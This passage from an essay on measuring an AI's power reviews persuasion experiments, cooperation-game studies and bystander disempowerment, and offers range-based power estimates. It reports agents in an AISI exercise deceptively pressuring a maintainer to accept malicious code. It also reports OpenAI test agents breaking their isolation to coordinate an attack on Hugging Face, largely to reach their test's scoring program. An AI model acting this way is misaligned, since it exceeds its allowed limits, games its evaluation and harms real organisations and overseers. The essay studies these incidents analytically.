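| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The worst-case figure gives no warning until the third AI unit arrives, and by then people can no longer stop the ruler by refusing. The best-case figure is no help because it was always 1. If the human units decide separately, the predicted figure gives a good early warning, rising from 0.06 to 0.49 while people can still stop the order from succeeding.

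But soldiers who receive an illegal order are likely to watch what other soldiers do. If all the human units make the same decision, the predicted figure stays at 0.2 and then jumps to 1, so it gives no more warning than the worst-case figure. An analyst can avoid forecasting the soldiers' decisions by counting how many human units could obey without making the order succeed. This count starts at two, falls to one after the first replacement, and reaches zero after the second, when the remaining three units would all have to refuse for the order to fail.

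These calculations treat the AI units as the ruler's tools. If an AI unit could refuse an order, the analyst should count it among the other agents, and the ruler's worst-case power would remain 0 no matter how many units the ruler replaced. The power to refuse would then pass from the soldiers to the AI systems, or to whoever controlled how they respond to orders. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that rulers may find AI attractive because, as long as they can control it, it won't challenge them for reasons of conscience as a human official might.

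## What is known about how people and other AI systems respond to an AI

The ruler's predicted power depends heavily on whether soldiers decide together or separately. Nobody can work that out from the definition of power, so, as adamShimi objected, somebody has to find out what the others will do. An analyst can use a forecast if the evidence is good, but with no evidence she has only the worst and best cases, which are as far apart as 0.4 and 0.8 in the operator example. The evidence available in 2026 is somewhere between good and nonexistent. It includes large experiments on people, tests of language models in games, and two incidents in which AI agents sought help that nobody had authorised.

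### How far AI systems change people's minds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with someone trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The persuader was either a person or an AI, and the researchers didn't say which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Compared with that group, agreement rose by these amounts:

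| Persuader | Rise in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters had researched the topics in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to a person's message length and writing speed. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

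In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers.

These results make it hard to defend a forecast that people will respond to an AI's requests the same way however it words them. But they don't measure how often an operator would approve a request. Someone whose agreement with a policy rises from 40 to 53 has not yet acted on it, and giving away part of a £1 bonus breaks no rules and puts no job at risk. The participants were also paid volunteers, who typically spent 10 to 14 minutes in conversation.

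When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. They also could not detect an effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. An AI that talks to the same operator every day might keep renewing its influence, but the researchers leave the effect of repeated conversations to future work.

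### Whether people catch an AI's mistakes

People also follow AI advice when nobody pressures them to. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong, so following its advice was usually a mistake.

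In the first of five experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while people who could consult it declined only 6% of the time. A later experiment paid 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. People who could consult the AI then declined 8% of the time and got 16% of the questions right, while people without it declined 41% of the time and got 27% right. Money did make people more careful, as those with access asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake. They got 11% right when nothing was at stake.

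This is strong evidence that people can trust an AI when they shouldn't. An analyst can't use it to estimate how often people do so in general, because the researchers picked the questions for their difficulty and the stakes were a few cents.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI's advice was right three quarters of the time. Participants rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice, so they could tell the two apart only slightly. They followed 68% of the correct advice and 56% of the incorrect advice with one version of the interface, and 77% and 65% with another. With the second version, they followed the AI more but were not much better at judging its advice. A company that sees its operator approving more requests should therefore not assume that the operator's judgement has improved.

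Experience seems to help people somewhat in spotting an AI's mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with people recruited online on questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong. In one condition, the tutors got 66% of these questions wrong and the online participants got 75.5% wrong. An analyst measuring the power of an AI that specialists will supervise shouldn't use figures from the general public or assume that specialists are immune to its errors.

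### One maintainer who refused

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used deception to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

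Unlike the participants in the experiments, the maintainer was looking after a real project and hadn't signed up for a study. The case shows that a person can turn down a capable and persistent AI agent. But by the usual statistical standard, one refusal rules out only approval rates above 95%, because maintainers who approved 95% of such requests would still refuse one in twenty. In the operator example, ruling out those rates would narrow the range for the AI's power from 0.4–0.8 to 0.4–0.77.

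Eleven refusals in a row would be much more informative, because by the same standard they would rule out approval rates above 24%. At rates that low the AI does best by working alone, so its power would be 0.4. This inference requires that the refusals come from similar people facing similar requests. Low approval rates also limit an agent less if it can approach many people, since it needs only one of them to say yes. If ten people each have an independent one-in-ten chance of approving, the chance that at least one does is 65%.

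AISI reports that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and it doesn't treat the episode as proof that people will resist. It also warns against generalising from the agents' behaviour, because its staff had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and they can't yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

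### AI agents that joined in

Other AI systems may respond to an AI quite differently from the maintainer. In the same month, OpenAI launched a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, uses the agents' messages and records of their reasoning to examine why they joined.

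Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 said one reason was to get access to the program scoring their test or information about it. Another agent had assigned work to 25 of them, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. AI tools sorted these responses, and the investigators didn't have time to check the sorting in detail. Some agents risked failing their own task to produce information for the others. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. METR describes one agent that declined to take part, and found none that tried to alert a human.

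In their reply about the jogger, Lovett and Pettit assumed that strangers rarely become a capable team, because each would have to discover what the others wanted. These agents started out separated, but within days hundreds of them were working on shared plans. Measuring what each could do alone would have badly underestimated what they could do together. They could also restrain one another, as when one agent asked the others whether it should email a real person and dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering.

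The 1,200 agents were only those that had found the message channel and used it, so the 58% (700) that helped is not the rate at which AI agents in general help each other. Many had also been given impossible tasks, which gave them a common reason to cheat, and most seem to have been copies of one model. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the main model involved was an internal OpenAI model and that another, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

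Copies of one model that read the same messages are likely to make similar choices, so 700 of their decisions are much weaker evidence than 700 independent ones. At the height of the attack, the vast majority of the agents using the channel were taking part. An analyst who assumed that about half of such a group would help might therefore get a moderate figure when, realistically, either nearly all or nearly none would.

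### How language models play cooperation games

Games give researchers more control over what each agent knows and wants. The most common is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 language models on this and 37 other games. The models behaved fairly similarly in coordination and competition games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

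Newer models cooperated at very different rates from older models by the same company. The cooperation rate rose from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, and fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. A forecast based on one version may therefore be useless after an update.

Behaviour could also change within a single game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. An observer who saw only the first nine rounds would have had little reason to expect this difference.

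The averages should be read with care because the most advanced models played only once in each combination of game and opponent, and their opponents followed fixed strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected, so its overall rate depends partly on which opponents Affonso chose. For this reason, the forecast in the formula for predicted power depends on what the measured agent does.

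Language models also adapt to other agents. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) played language models against 240 classic strategies, and the models adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent switched strategy partway through. Freezing one agent's policy, as Harris and simonsdsuo did with their simulated human, would represent such agents poorly.

It can be hard to tell whether such behaviour fits an equilibrium forecast. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that models kept cooperating about 90% of the time through round 15 of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An earlier version of the paper compared this with constant defection, the equilibrium for players who know which round is last. But the researchers had not told the models when the game would end, and without that knowledge cooperation can also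 be an equilibrium. They have since corrected the comparison.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that an analyst who lacks data on people would be misled if she used language models in their place. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when their partners kept changing. Most of the models cooperated more than people did, and some cooperated more with changing partners than with fixed ones.

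Suppose another AI system replaces the human operator and approves requests as often as it cooperates in Affonso's games, though no study shows that it would. If the analyst knows only that the replacement is one of the 25 models, the requesting AI's power could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.61. If she knows that it is one of Anthropic's four frontier models, which cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, the range is 0.60 to 0.61. This narrower range would apply only until somebody replaced the model.

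### What happens to a third person

So far the person responding to the AI has also been the person it is dealing with. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study what happens to a bystander when an AI assistant helps somebody else. They measure how much a person's actions affect where things end up a few steps later:

$$E_i^H(s;\pi_A) = I\left(A^i_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s\right)$$

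Here $A^i_{0:H-1}$ is what person *i* does over the next *H* steps, $S_H$ is the resulting state, and $\pi_A$ is the assistant's policy. *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much an observer learns about the resulting state from knowing the actions. If a bystander is equally likely to step left or right and each step leads to a different square, the mutual information is 1 bit. It drops to 0 bits if the assistant freezes her in place, because she ends up in the same square whatever she tries.

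The researchers add up these values over time, with later steps counting for less, to get a total $J_B$ for the bystander. Her disempowerment is

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

where $\pi_A^{\text{ref}}$ is a reference assistant that acts at random. A positive number means that she has less effect on her surroundings than she would have had with the random assistant.

They tested this on 400 small grids, each containing a user, a bystander, boxes and an assistant that could move boxes. One kind of assistant tried to increase the user's own effect on the future, by the measure above. Another inferred the user's goal and tried to help with it. The bystander lost out in these shares of the grids:

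| What the assistant could do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The gap in the last row may come from what each assistant assumes about the bystander. The first kind calculates the user's prospects as if the bystander moved at random, so it already allows for her getting in the way. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second kind treats her movements as interference with the user's goal and freezes her to stop it. If they are right, building an assumption about other people into an AI's objective can change how the AI treats them.

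The percentages count every grid in which the bystander lost anything, however little. She also keeps to a planned route toward her goal and never adapts, whereas a real bystander might complain to the user, switch the assistant off, or give up. So the results show that helping one person can disempower another without any intention to harm, but not how often this would happen in an office or a hospital.

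The researchers also tried an assistant that gave equal weight to the user and the bystander. In 106 grids where the bystander had been losing out, her empowerment rose in 52% and showed no significant change in the rest, but the user collected less reward. A measure of human power that covered only the user would have counted this as a loss. The operator example has the same problem, since an operator who approves a request may be giving away somebody else's options.

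### Working with a range of responses

An analyst who has some evidence, but not enough for a single forecast, can use a set of plausible forecasts. She calculates predicted power under each one and reports the lowest and highest results:

$$\underline{W} = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\left[\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{b \sim p(\cdot \mid a)}\, r(a,b)\right], \qquad \overline{W} = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\left[\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{b \sim p(\cdot \mid a)}\, r(a,b)\right]$$

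$\mathcal{P}$ is the set of forecasts she considers plausible. If it contains a single forecast, both figures equal ordinary predicted power.

Suppose the operator approved 10 of the last 20 requests. A standard 95% confidence interval for the approval rate runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. At 0.3, the AI asks for help only with goal 1 and achieves it with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. It works alone on goal 2 and achieves it with probability 0.5, so its power is 0.42. At 0.7, it asks for help with both goals and achieves them with probabilities 0.66 and 0.55, so its power is 0.605. The 20 records narrow the range of possible power from 0.4–0.8 to 0.42–0.605. With 100 approvals in 200 requests, that range would be 0.47–0.53.

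The confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which requests the operator approved. It is reliable only if the next request is like the last twenty, which may stop being true if the AI learns to write more persuasive requests. The persuasion experiments suggest that the upper end should then be higher, but they don't show how much higher.

The company can do without an exact forecast by working backwards from the decision. The AI's power passes the company's limit of 0.6 when the operator approves more than about 69% of requests, so the company only needs to know whether the approval rate could plausibly go above that, which it can watch for.

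The figure of 0.605 also depends on the AI knowing that the operator approves 70% of requests. If it knew only that the rate was between 30% and 70%, and wanted the best guarantee, it would ask for help only with goal 1. Its average would then be 0.58, which is below the limit, even if the true rate were 70%. A cautious analyst should assume that the AI has worked out the rate.

### Weighing the worst case against the best

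When nobody can say which responses are plausible, another option is to mix the two extremes. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for choosing under this kind of ignorance, which gives some weight to the worst possible result of an action and the rest to the best. Applied to the two power figures, it gives

$$\alpha \times \text{worst-case power} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{best-case power}$$

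where α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how pessimistic the analyst wants to be. With α = 0.5, the AI's power is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Mixing the finished figures gives the AI too much credit, because it has one plan for an operator who refuses and another for an operator who approves. A version closer to Hurwicz's rule makes the AI choose a single action for each goal:

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\left[\max_{a}\left(\alpha \min_{b} r(a,b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{b} r(a,b)\right)\right]$$

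With α = 0.5, the AI's power is 0.5, the same as when the operator approves half of all requests. This version never gives a higher figure than the first.

Either way, the choice of α can determine whether the company restricts the AI. By the first formula, the AI scores 0.64 if α is 0.4 and 0.56 if α is 0.6, and the company would restrict it in only one of these cases. No experiment can show which value is right, because α describes the analyst's caution, not the operator's habits. A cautious analyst would choose a low α when measuring an AI's power and a high α when measuring people's.

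The rule also ignores everything between the extremes. It gives the same figure for an operator who has approved 199 of the last 200 requests as for one who has refused 199 of them, since either could in principle approve or refuse everything. The analyst can avoid this by mixing the ends of the plausible range instead. With α = 0.5, the range from 0.42 to 0.605 gives about 0.51. But the narrower range from 0.50 to 0.52 would also give 0.51, and it would give the company much less reason to investigate further.

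It is therefore better to report the range itself, along with the approval rate behind each end. Anyone who follows the range over time should also check why it has moved. The first twenty records lowered the top of the range from 0.8 to 0.605, although neither the AI nor the operator had changed. The same records could make a real increase look like a decrease. If approved requests came to succeed every time, one of the four changes considered earlier, the top would rise to 0.745, still below the 0.8 that the analyst reported when she knew nothing about the operator.
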